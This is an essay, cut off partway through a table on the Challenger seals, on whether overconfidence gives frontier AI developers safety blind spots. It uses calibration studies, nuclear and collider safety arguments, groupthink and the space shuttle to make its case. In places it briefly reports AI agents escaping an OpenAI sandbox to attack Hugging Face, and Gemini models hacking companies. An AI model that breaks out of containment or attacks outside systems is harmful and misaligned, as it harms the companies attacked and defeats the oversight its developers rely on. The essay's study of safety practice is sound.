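# Overconfidence and safety blind spots in frontier AI development

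## What would it mean for overconfidence to create a safety blind spot?

Overconfidence is having more confidence in a judgement, ability or design than its track record justifies. Researchers have blamed it for wars, strikes, lawsuits, failed businesses and stock-market bubbles, as Moore and Healy note in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008). Critics now also accuse frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, of overconfidence. The strong form of this criticism is that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their rivals trust their own judgement so much that they keep overlooking dangers, and that nearly all these oversights lead them to treat a system as safer than it is.

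David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches, made this case in an essay for The Atlantic explaining why he resigned in the autumn of 2026. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his view that the moment needs a humility that "isn't natural for people who have succeeded through their extreme confidence". OpenAI responded that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. Robinson's three and a half years at the company give his account some weight, but he inferred his colleagues' confidence from the way they worked, and nobody measured it.

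A safety blind spot matters more in frontier AI than in most products because the developers themselves say human extinction is a possible outcome. Mafinyani (2026), in *To regulate or not to regulate AI?*, notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-line statement on extinction risk in 2023. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. Many researchers outside the companies are about as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, according to Alexander (2026) in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*.

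These numbers also make the charge of overconfidence harder to state, because someone who gives human extinction a 10% chance does not seem too sure that all will be well. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a November Axios report that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most capable internal models. So the overconfidence, if it exists, must be narrower than general optimism about AI. It is most likely the belief that the company will notice trouble in time and know how to fix it.

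### Three forms of overconfidence

Moore and Healy showed that psychologists had been using one word for three different errors. The AI examples below are invented.

- Overestimation is thinking that one did better than one did. A student believes he got five quiz questions right when he got three. An AI developer overestimates itself if it believes that its tests catch nine in ten dangerous behaviours and they catch six.
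- Overplacement is wrongly thinking oneself better than others. A student guesses that her score was the best in the class when half the class beat her. If the staff of four rival AI companies are each sure that theirs is the most careful, at least three of the four groups overplace themselves.
- Overprecision is too much certainty that a belief is accurate, and it shows in ranges that are too narrow. A developer is overprecise if it puts the chance of a model escaping its test environment at between one and two in a thousand, having run too few tests to exclude one in fifty.

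Psychologists usually test for overprecision by asking people for a range they are 90% sure contains some figure, such as the length of the Nile. These ranges contain the true figure less than half the time.

A vain person might seem likely to commit all three errors at once. In fact overestimation and overplacement tend to turn up on opposite kinds of task, and Moore and Healy's explanation needs no vanity at all. After a quiz, a person combines the score she expected beforehand, $m$, with her gut feeling about how it went, $y$. Her best estimate of her score $X$ is

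$$E[X \mid y] = \alpha m + (1-\alpha)\,y,$$

where $\alpha$ lies between zero and one and grows as the gut feeling becomes less reliable. Suppose she expected 5 out of 10, the quiz was hard, she scored 2, and her gut feeling says 2. With $\alpha$ at one third she will guess 3, an overestimate. About other people she knows even less, so her guess for them stays closer to 5, and she concludes that she did worse than they did. On an easy quiz both errors reverse.

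Keeping a frontier model safe seems to be a hard task, like a difficult quiz. If the theory applies here, developers would overestimate their own safety but rank themselves below their rivals. Applying it is a stretch, because the theory concerns people judging tasks they have just done. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the AI commentator Zvi reports the opposite ranking among some Anthropic staff. By his account, they expect to muddle through because they are better at "operational excellence" than everyone else, and they think all the problems are prosaic. That would still fit the theory, since people rank themselves too highly against others on tasks they think are easy. But this is one writer's paraphrase of private conversations, so it is weak evidence.

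A single failure does not show that a company was overconfident. If it gives each of a hundred releases a 99% chance of being safe and one goes badly, its confidence was about right, however bad the failure. Overconfidence shows only over many judgements, and nobody can check those judgements for it if the company never states a probability. *elifland's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that loose use of the word lets people score easy points when they mean only that someone's probabilities are wrong in some way. General psychological research is also not enough to establish how overconfident AI developers are. The experiments in *Overconfidence is universal?* found systematic differences between four populations, and between subjects, levels of knowledge and incentives.

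Hubris is overconfidence combined with a belief that one's own group is exempt from the limits or lessons that apply to others. A company can overestimate its tests and still study air crashes carefully. It would show hubris if it dismissed the crashes as the mistakes of lesser engineers.

Insularity, or relying on people with the same training, assumptions and interests to check one another's work, can produce much the same result without arrogance. In the passage Zvi reproduces, Robinson says that, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aeroplanes or nuclear reactors safe. That might reflect disdain for those fields, or just where a software company looks for staff. Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, agreed publicly that safety engineering from other fields is not well enough established in AI.

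### What counts as a safety blind spot

A safety blind spot is a way of failing that an organisation could have found with information within its reach, but did not look for or did not act on. If no available test or expert could have revealed the failure, the organisation was unlucky, or reckless to proceed, but it had no blind spot in this sense.

Some blind spots are failures that nobody imagined. A team might list everything that one AI program could do wrong and never ask what several hundred could do together. The sociologist Barry Turner called such cases "failures of foresight" and traced them to shared beliefs about which hazards are real (recounted in Barkett, Graham and colleagues, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, 2026).

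In other cases, someone did imagine the failure, but the organisation judged the risk negligible. Overprecision is most directly harmful here, because an organisation that rounds a probability down to zero also skips the test that could have corrected its estimate.

In the remaining cases, people noticed a problem but the organisation did not act. Barkett and colleagues point out that a developer may record the findings of its red team, which attacks the company's own system to expose weaknesses, without letting those findings affect the release decision. More imagination would not help such a company, which already has the information but lacks a way to get it from the person who holds it to the person who decides.

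An organisation's mistakes are systematic if they tend in the same direction and recur across projects. In the laboratory, overprecision does seem to have a consistent direction. *Overestimating the Self, Outranking the Group*, a study of young decision-makers, relays the argument that it is not mainly statistical noise. For AI companies, recurrence is easier to show than a shared direction. Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, lists an attack by OpenAI's models on another company in July, further breaches that OpenAI announced on 16 September, and Google's announcement two days later that its Gemini models had hacked three companies in May.

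It is much harder to show that a developer's errors lean toward overconfidence. A developer whose errors were random would sometimes hold back a harmless model, but that mistake leaves almost no trace because no customer complains and no investigator writes a report. A list of incidents will therefore look like a list of overconfident decisions whether or not the developer was overconfident.

### How a frontier AI project runs

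Developers train a frontier model rather than write it line by line. In Mafinyani's description, a neural network starts as noise, and an automatic process reshapes it over millions of scored attempts, with higher scores for answers that graders consider useful and honest. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, told Axios for *Behind the Curtain* that developers grow a model's behaviour more than they design it. They then have to find out how the model behaves. Safety judgements begin during training, when developers choose what to reward and how closely to watch. Mafinyani reports that developers run more training environments, the practice tasks on which a model is scored, than they have staff to supervise.

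The next step is evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers give the model a task and observe its behavior. For dangerous skills such as hacking, they use a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a program under test away from real systems. The developer has to judge whether the tests cover the dangers that matter and whether the sandbox will contain the model. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's sandboxes failed to do so, and AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A test that finds no problems is hard to interpret, since it can mean that the model is safe or that the testers looked for the wrong things.

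Employees may use a model before its release. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports a warning from researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that developers have often run models internally without safeguards. If they are right, a safety review that waits until release comes after this internal use has begun.

Developers usually decide whether to release a model under a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model reaches a set level. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, which Robinson helped to draft. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 after the model did poorly in internal tests of whether it keeps to its intended goals. This case counts against the strong claim, at least as a claim about every decision.

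The company that wants to sell the model also writes the framework and runs the tests. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that self-evaluation has built-in faults: the company gains from releasing the model, its evaluators are biased, and occasional testing leaves gaps. These faults can exist even if nobody is overconfident. The usual remedy is a third-party evaluator, which is an outside body that tests the developer's models or reviews its safety claims. In September 2026, Anthropic voluntarily committed to giving outside evaluators the same access as an employee, and OpenAI matched this with its own voluntary commitment within a day.

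Under iterative deployment, a developer releases systems in steps and improves its safeguards in response to the problems that use reveals. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that OpenAI relies heavily on this method, and it is Robinson's main target. Zvi reproduces an argument about it between Miles Brundage, who regrets having helped to spread the idea, and an OpenAI employee who posts as roon. Brundage accepts that some lessons come only from use, but objects that the phrase gave companies an excuse to release systems with flaws they already knew about. roon replied that the method was a massive success, and that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, developers will have learned that from iterative deployment too. But the method works only while failures are small enough to recover from.

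No framework covers every odd reading in a log. When no rule settles the matter, how an organisation treats danger depends on its safety culture, the habits and priorities its people share. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) stresses that this culture grows out of how people in an organisation deal with one another, and that managers cannot install it like a device and expect a predictable drop in risk.

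### From confidence to harm

The causal chain to test is that developers are surer of a system than they should be, so they run fewer or weaker checks, which miss a way the system can fail, and that failure does harm.

Psychologists have some evidence that overconfidence leads to weak checks. *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise* cites studies in which managers took on too much debt because they underestimated how much their firm's fortunes could vary, and others in which people with excessive faith in their beliefs discounted the views of those around them. People who are too sure also do too little to protect themselves. These findings concern individuals and firms in ordinary business, though, and an engineering team with a formal review process may behave better or worse.

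*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses a fictional story to show each step by which overconfidence can create a safety blind spot. A chief risk officer warns that her company's next model could help attackers break into critical systems. The other executives reply that the current safeguards work well, that competitors have done much less, and that research will have improved the safeguards by the release date. She signs off on the model. Months after its release, an inexperienced hacker uses it to get further into a large bank's network than any hacker had before, but the attack fails. The company stops the model from giving that particular kind of help. When the company considers building an even larger model, the executives cite the hacker's failure as proof that the system works.

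It is easy to find overestimation and overplacement in those replies. But the same events would fit four rival explanations:

- Commercial pressure. The executives may see the danger well enough and go ahead because a rival would otherwise overtake them. Hindustan Times describes OpenAI and Anthropic as racing each other towards stock-market listings while admitting that they could lose control of their systems. Barkett and colleagues use the name "amoral calculator" for the decision-maker who knowingly trades safety for gain.
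- Ignorance that no one could have cured. Robinson himself says of making AI systems keep to human goals that the trouble is not a shortage of effort or money: "we don't know how". If so, more modest developers would have missed the same failures, unless their modesty had led them to stop.
- Ordinary lack of care or resources. In the story the company hired its risk officer only to comply with regulation. A firm can skip a test because nobody had the time, with no belief about the result either way.
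- Hindsight bias, the tendency, once an outcome is known, to think it was more foreseeable than it was. The officer's warning stands out because the attack came. A reader never hears about the warnings that came to nothing.

These explanations can also combine. Pressure to release may make people confident, since a manager who needs a model to be safe by June has a reason to find the tests convincing. Barkett and colleagues write that the engineers and managers who approved the last launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* sincerely believed it was safe. Their organisation was under heavy pressure to fly.

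Distinguishing overconfidence from other explanations for a failure requires evidence from before the failure, such as a forecast, a risk estimate, or the minutes of a meeting in which somebody dropped a test because the answer seemed obvious. Such evidence is scarce. Collins observes in *Overconfidence* that stories in which overconfidence causes a downfall rarely include any measure of it taken beforehand, and that they often use findings about one form of overconfidence to explain a failure that involved another.

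## How well do experts and project teams judge their own chance of error?

Researchers can measure overconfidence directly by asking people how sure they are before anyone knows the answer, then comparing how often they were wrong with how often they expected to be. People are well calibrated if the things they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. Specialists often fail this test on their own subject, although a few professions pass it easily.

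### Confidence ranges that miss

When people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the answer, the ranges are much too narrow, and asking for wider ones helps less than one might expect. In *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors*, Alpert and Raiffa (1982) asked business students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answer. About 43% of the answers fell outside, when the students should have expected 2%. Alpert and Raiffa then taught another group about the problem and showed them their own scores. That group's misses fell from 34% to 19%, still more than nine times the expected 2%.

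Professionals have also judged their chance of error badly in their own fields, which are arguably a fairer test than quiz questions. In *Reliability of Embankment Performance Predictions*, Hynes and Vanmarcke (1976) asked seven well-known geotechnical engineers to predict how high a test embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way, and to give a range with a 50% chance of containing the answer. All seven ranges missed. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the engineers all judged the same embankment and unusual clay there could have misled all of them. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) had far more data in *Managerial Miscalibration*, which used finance chiefs' forecasts of the American stock market over about a decade. The market's return fell within the executives' 80% ranges only 36% of the time.

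In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) found that even physicists, who publish an error bar with almost every measurement, had consistently understated their errors in historical measurements of quantities such as the speed of light. They compared this with the overconfidence that psychologists find in the laboratory. Part of an error bar reflects random scatter, which physicists can reduce by measuring again. The rest covers systematic errors, such as those from a badly adjusted instrument that gives the same wrong answer every time, and physicists have to use judgement to estimate these.

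Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, did a much larger study, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He took every pair of measurements of the same quantity and divided the gap between them by their combined uncertainty:

$$z = \frac{|x_1 - x_2|}{\sqrt{u_1^2 + u_2^2}},$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two results and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are their stated uncertainties. If the error bars are right and errors follow the usual bell curve, $z$ should exceed 2 in about one pair in twenty and should almost never exceed 5. Bailey's results were very different:

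| Field | Pairs with $z$ above 2 | Pairs with $z$ above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, with correct error bars | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

I think the most important feature of these numbers is how the problem grows towards the extremes.

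Particle physicists judged their ordinary errors fairly well. A $z$ above 1 occurred in 41% of their pairs, compared with the 32% that the bell curve predicts. But they greatly underestimated their chance of being badly wrong, which matters most for safety. A $z$ above 5 occurred in 24 of every thousand pairs, while the bell curve predicts fewer than one in a million.

Large errors tend to come from things nobody thought to check. For the first five years that a large particle collider ran near Geneva, physicists did not know that local trains were disturbing their measurements. Current leaked from the railway into the ground, flowed along the collider's vacuum pipe and changed its magnetic field. Repeating the measurements would not have removed this error.

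Bailey's data don't show what the physicists privately believed, and some of them probably knew that their error bars left out unknown mistakes. Particle physicists as a group learned this after many false discoveries, and began to count a result as a discovery only at five standard deviations, a threshold that would be much stricter than necessary if everyone's error bars were right.

### Plans that overrun

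Project teams also underestimate how long their work will take and what it will cost, even when they know that similar projects overran. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 55. Even when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as it possibly could, they predicted an average of only 49 days.

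Builders of roads, railways and bridges have a similar record. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared forecast and actual costs for 258 transport projects. Nearly nine in ten cost more than planned, and the average overrun was 28% overall and 45% for rail.

Flyvbjerg and his colleagues blamed these overruns on lying, not overconfidence. Promoters have a reason to underestimate costs when they want a project approved. The researchers argued that forecasters would have learned from honest errors, yet the overruns had not shrunk in 70 years. But honest forecasters may also fail to learn if they leave a project long before its final cost is known. The students had little to gain from a false forecast and still got it wrong, so the planning fallacy does not require dishonesty. A company's missed schedule could come from either overconfidence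 or dishonesty, and the size of the overrun does not help to distinguish them.

### Where experts are well calibrated

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, found that when American forecasters gave a particular chance of rain, it rained at close to that rate. A forecaster states a probability, finds out within a day whether it rained, and does this hundreds of times a year.

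Doctors in one clinic were far less well calibrated. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981), in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, recorded doctors' estimates of the chance that patients with a cough had pneumonia. Of the patients they thought almost certain to have it, fewer than one in five did. The doctors erred towards caution, which makes sense when missing a case is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, so poor calibration does not always make people take more risk.

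In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) concluded that even talented, senior experts develop trustworthy intuitions only if their field has stable patterns and they get enough feedback to learn them.

People who estimate the risk of rare accidents get almost no feedback. Suppose one engineer thinks that a plant has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year, and another thinks it is one in 100. The chance of going 20 years without one is 98% if the first engineer is right and 82% if the second is. Twenty years without an accident is therefore only weak evidence for the first estimate, although the two differ by a factor of ten. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 trials, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, and the trials have to resemble real use.

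Frontier AI developers get plenty of fast feedback about whether a model can write working code but very little about whether it would cause a catastrophe, and they replace the model every few months. Their skill at judging a model's coding ability is therefore poor evidence that they can judge its risk of causing a catastrophe.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Where experience cannot settle a small probability, experts have to calculate it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the chance of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. Call the disaster $X$ and the statement that the argument is sound $A$. Either $A$ is true or it is not, so the full probability of disaster is

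$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A).$$

The calculation supplies only $P(X \mid A)$, the chance of disaster given a sound argument. The other numbers have to come from somewhere else.

Suppose that a safety team puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. Its argument looks excellent, and only one in a thousand arguments this good contains a serious flaw. Even if this one is flawed, disaster remains unlikely, with a chance of one in a thousand. The total is

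$$0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6},$$

or about one in a million, which is a thousand times the team's figure. Nearly all of this risk comes from the possibility that the team made a mistake. If the team worked for another year and reduced its own figure to one in a trillion, the total would hardly change. It would do much more good to spend the year looking for mistakes.

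The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than one in a thousand for most arguments. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every paper got the scrutiny that papers in top journals get. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws could be higher. But biomedical papers are a crude guide to a physics report that many experts have checked, and nobody has a good estimate of the error rate for safety arguments.

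An argument can fail in several places:

- The theory may be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat.
- The model may leave out something that the theory covers. An astronomer can apply gravity correctly to an asteroid and forget a planet that pulls it off course.
- The calculation may contain a slip. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

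Small chances of error add up over a long argument. Before Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States started a new particle collider, physicists calculated the risk that it would create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the Earth into more of itself. They put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing at least one error, which is more than a million times the stated risk.

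The collider's safety argument turned out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth and Moon having survived natural collisions of the same kind. But people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had run for five years. Their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so they found no danger that the flaw had hidden.

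That outcome matters for the weakest part of the formula, $P(X \mid \neg A)$, the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Most mistakes in a proof that something is safe do not make it dangerous. Ord and colleagues admit that this number is very hard to estimate. For the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful machine near Geneva, they supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that one in 10,000 safety arguments of this kind has a serious flaw. The chance of destroying the Earth given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without an argument. A physicist might reasonably think that 0.15% is already far too high, and the formula provides no way to settle the dispute.

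The formula is much more damaging to extremely small probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on the collider's safety, spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. Accepting that figure as an overall probability would require more certainty in the argument than anyone has ever had in a complex argument. In print, Mangano and Steven Giddings more usefully gave several reasons for safety instead of a probability. They argued that black holes from the collider would evaporate, that any that did not would probably keep an electric charge, and that even stable, neutral ones would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. A mistake in one argument does not invalidate the others unless they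 all rest on the same error.

Doubt about an argument could, in general, lower the estimated risk as well as raise it, which is one objection to the method. But an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. A second objection is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no known way for a pencil to do this, so not dropping it is just as likely to end the world, and the two risks cancel. This reply works for pencils but is harder to apply to dangers with a speculative mechanism.

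They acknowledge that their own argument might also be wrong. But even someone who gives it only a 10% chance of being right should raise the one-in-a-billion figure to about one in ten million.

### Two calculations at Los Alamos

The physicists who built the first atomic bombs had to judge their own chance of error. They worried that the heat of an explosion might start nuclear fusion in the nitrogen of the air and that the reaction would spread until it burned the whole atmosphere. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, J. Robert Oppenheimer had considered the possibility by 1942, and several scientists then calculated that it could not happen.

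Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the case in Los Alamos report LA-602 in 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the energy fusion would add to a region of hot air with the energy the region would lose as radiation. If the losses are always larger, the reaction dies out. Where they did not know a number, they deliberately chose one that favored the reaction, such as by assuming that nitrogen nuclei reacted every time they collided. The losses were still larger, although the margin became uncomfortably small at the highest temperatures. They then described a further effect that would drain energy from a large fireball. They conceded at the end that some more complicated form of burning remained a distant possibility. They also wrote that the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support, and that more work was highly desirable.

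Later calculations supported them. In 1979 two physicists at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, calculated that igniting the oceans would take about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

According to a popular story, the Manhattan Project went ahead because the chance of igniting the atmosphere was slightly under three in a million. Inside Science traces the story to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who was recalling a conversation with the physicist Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, rejected the figure and wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He was right about the physics, but in 1945 that conclusion still depended on a theoretical argument. Teller told a colleague that October that the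 first test had carried more risk than a later hydrogen bomb would, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from what they knew.

Eight years after LA-602, scientists from the same laboratory badly miscalculated the yield of a hydrogen bomb. The test, called Castle Bravo, took place at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Brookings puts the predicted yield at five to six megatons, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* puts it at six to seven, and Ord and colleagues give a range of four to eight. The bomb released 15 megatons, nearly twice the top of the widest range. Its fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers had expected only the lighter one, lithium-6, to contribute, but lithium-7 also reacted and supplied much of the energy.

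Fallout from the 1954 Castle Bravo test spread over 7,000 square miles. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) reports that about 665 islanders received excessive doses, and calls Bravo the only American nuclear test to cause prompt harm to civilians. The fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died.

The designers of Castle Bravo understood the relevant nuclear theory and knew that a mistake could be deadly, but their model was missing a reaction. The caution in LA-602 would have only partly protected against this kind of error, because choosing a pessimistic value for every number in a model doesn't account for a reaction the model leaves out. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did look beyond the main reaction, at protons and at the products of earlier reactions, and they said openly that they might have missed something, a habit other teams can copy more easily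 than the physics.

Castle Bravo shows that excellent physicists with every reason to get the answer right can still miss a serious flaw in their work. We cannot use it to estimate how often weapons designers were wrong, because it is famous for their error. Calculating a fair error rate would require every yield prediction the laboratory made.

### How selection favours the optimist

Builders can be too optimistic as a group even if nobody in the field is biased. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider situations in which any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone. All want the best for the group, and they are as likely to underestimate the action's value as to overestimate it. But the action happens if even one person thinks it is a good idea, so whether it happens depends on the most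 optimistic estimate.

Suppose that building a certain AI system carries a true 10% risk of disaster. Five labs estimate the risk independently, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of five percentage points. Each lab builds if its estimate is below 5%, which requires an error of more than one standard deviation in the hopeful direction. The chance of that is about 16% for any one lab. The chance that at least one of the five builds is

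$$1 - (1 - 0.16)^5 \approx 0.58.$$

So the system probably gets built, even though the average lab estimates the risk correctly and would refuse to build it. With ten labs, the chance that it gets built rises to about 82%. Every lab that builds has underestimated the risk by more than half, and the typical builder believes the risk is between 2% and 3%. A reporter who interviewed only the builders would find them sincere but much too confident, and might conclude that the industry was arrogant.

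The same thing can happen inside a company. People who think the work is too dangerous are less likely to join and more likely to leave, as Robinson left OpenAI. The staff who remain will tend to have the lowest estimates of the risk, even if working there doesn't change anyone's judgement.

In the best-known historical case, a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Many other landowners could have released rabbits but had not. Rabbits became one of the country's worst pests.

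Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. One way is to reason like a sensible bidder at an auction, who bids less than her own estimate of the item's worth because the winner has often overestimated it. A lab could ask what the risk would probably be if its own estimate were the lowest of the five. In one version of their model, two people should each act only if the benefit appears to exceed zero by about half a standard deviation of the error, and four people should each require a full standard deviation.

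*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that history does not support the advice to wait for general agreement, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. People who acted without such agreement have also done a great deal of good, and waiting for it would have stopped some of them. The mathematics is sound, but there is disagreement about how often acting alone is harmful and how bad the harm is. The case for waiting is strongest where one mistake would be irreversible.

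The example also assumes that the labs' errors are independent. If all five relied on the same tests and published research, they would tend to make the same errors. In the extreme case, they would all reach the same estimate, and the chance of anyone building would fall from 58% to 16%. But whenever one lab built, all five would, so none would be left to object.

### Groups that agree too easily

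A company might hope to catch individual errors by having several people review each decision. In *Victims of Groupthink*, Janis (1972) gave the most famous account of how this can fail. He studied decisions such as the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, which President Kennedy's advisers approved despite serious weaknesses in the plan. Janis argued that when a close-knit group is cut off from outside opinion and its leader makes his preference clear, members come to value agreement more than finding out whether the plan will work. They keep their doubts to themselves, and each takes the others' silence as support.

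The evidence for Janis's groupthink theory is mixed. Janis chose his cases knowing how they had turned out, so he could easily find signs of groupthink in the failures. Flowers (1977), in *A Laboratory Test of Some Implications of Janis's Groupthink Hypothesis*, varied the leader's style and how well team members knew one another. Teams whose leaders encouraged discussion suggested more solutions and used more of the available facts. Closeness, which is central to Janis's account, made no clear difference. Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, reviewed the research and found little support for the theory as a whole. Kramer (1998), in *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later*, used newly released records to argue that Kennedy's political calculations explained more than his advisers' wish to agree.

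The evidence is strongest for the effect of the leader. A chief executive who announces that a model is ready before asking for the safety team's view will probably hear fewer objections, whether or not the team is close-knit. There is much less reason to think that close-knit teams are dangerous in general.

Reviewers can also make the same mistake without any pressure to agree, because they share a false belief. For more than 30 years, biologists reported that human cells have 48 chromosomes, when the correct number is 46. Between 1935 and 1941, physicists' measurements of the speed of light agreed well with one another but were about 17 kilometres per second too low. In both cases, asking a second expert would have produced the same wrong answer.

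A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that three reviewers check a system, and each has a 20% chance of missing a given flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

$$0.2^3 = 0.008,$$

or 0.8%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the flaw lies in an assumption that all three share, in which case none of them will find it. The chance that they all miss it becomes

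$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.008 \approx 0.107.$$

That is about 10.7%, or 13 times as high. A manager who assumed that three approvals were independent would badly overestimate the review's reliability.

Adding more reviewers of the same kind barely helps. A fourth lowers the chance of missing a flaw to 10.1%, and even a hundred could not lower it below 10%. An outsider who does not share the assumption helps far more, even if she is less skilled. If she misses half of all flaws, including half of those that depend on the shared assumption, adding her to the original three reviewers lowers the chance to about 5.4%.

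These numbers are invented, and no AI developer has published real ones, but they make Robinson's remark about never meeting a colleague from aviation or nuclear power more precise. Such a colleague might know little about neural networks and miss many flaws that an OpenAI engineer would catch. Her value would depend on how many of the engineers' mistakes come from assumptions they all share, and the engineers are badly placed to estimate that.

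## How did repeated success hide known dangers in the Space Shuttle programme?

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, because a seal in one of its booster rockets failed. Engineers had been finding damage to these seals for more than four years, but none of it had destroyed a shuttle, and the people responsible for the boosters had gradually come to accept it.

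NASA bought the boosters from Morton Thiokol. Each booster was a stack of steel cases packed with solid fuel. Where two cases met, a pair of rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, kept the burning gas inside. The second ring was a backup in case the first leaked. Engineers relied on a layer of putty to keep the heat away from both rings, so they did not expect either to burn.

### Damage that became acceptable

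Thiokol's engineers had calculated that the pressure inside the rocket would push the joint closed. When they tested a case with pressurised water in 1977, the joint opened by up to 52 thousandths of an inch, which loosened the rings' grip. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in 1986 that Thiokol did not think this would cause significant problems. But Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called the unchanged design unacceptable. He then drafted two memos for his branch chief to sign, the first of which warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The commission found no reply to either memo.

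In December 1982, Marshall accepted that the second ring might not work once the joint had opened. It reclassified the joint as a part that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so officials signed a waiver in the week before the next launch. Several of the managers involved still believed the second ring would nearly always work.

By then the rings had already begun to burn. NASA and Thiokol found a reason to keep flying after each new kind of damage:

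| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas eroded a first ring to a depth of 0.053 inches | NASA's top-level review before the next flight did not mention it |
| February 1984 | Gas eroded rings in two joints | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a test ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed |
| January 1985 | Soot got past first rings, and heat reached a second ring for the first time | Thiokol judged the condition undesirable but acceptable |
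| April 1985 | A first ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, and the second ring eroded too | Marshall placed a formal constraint on later launches, then waived it six times in a row |

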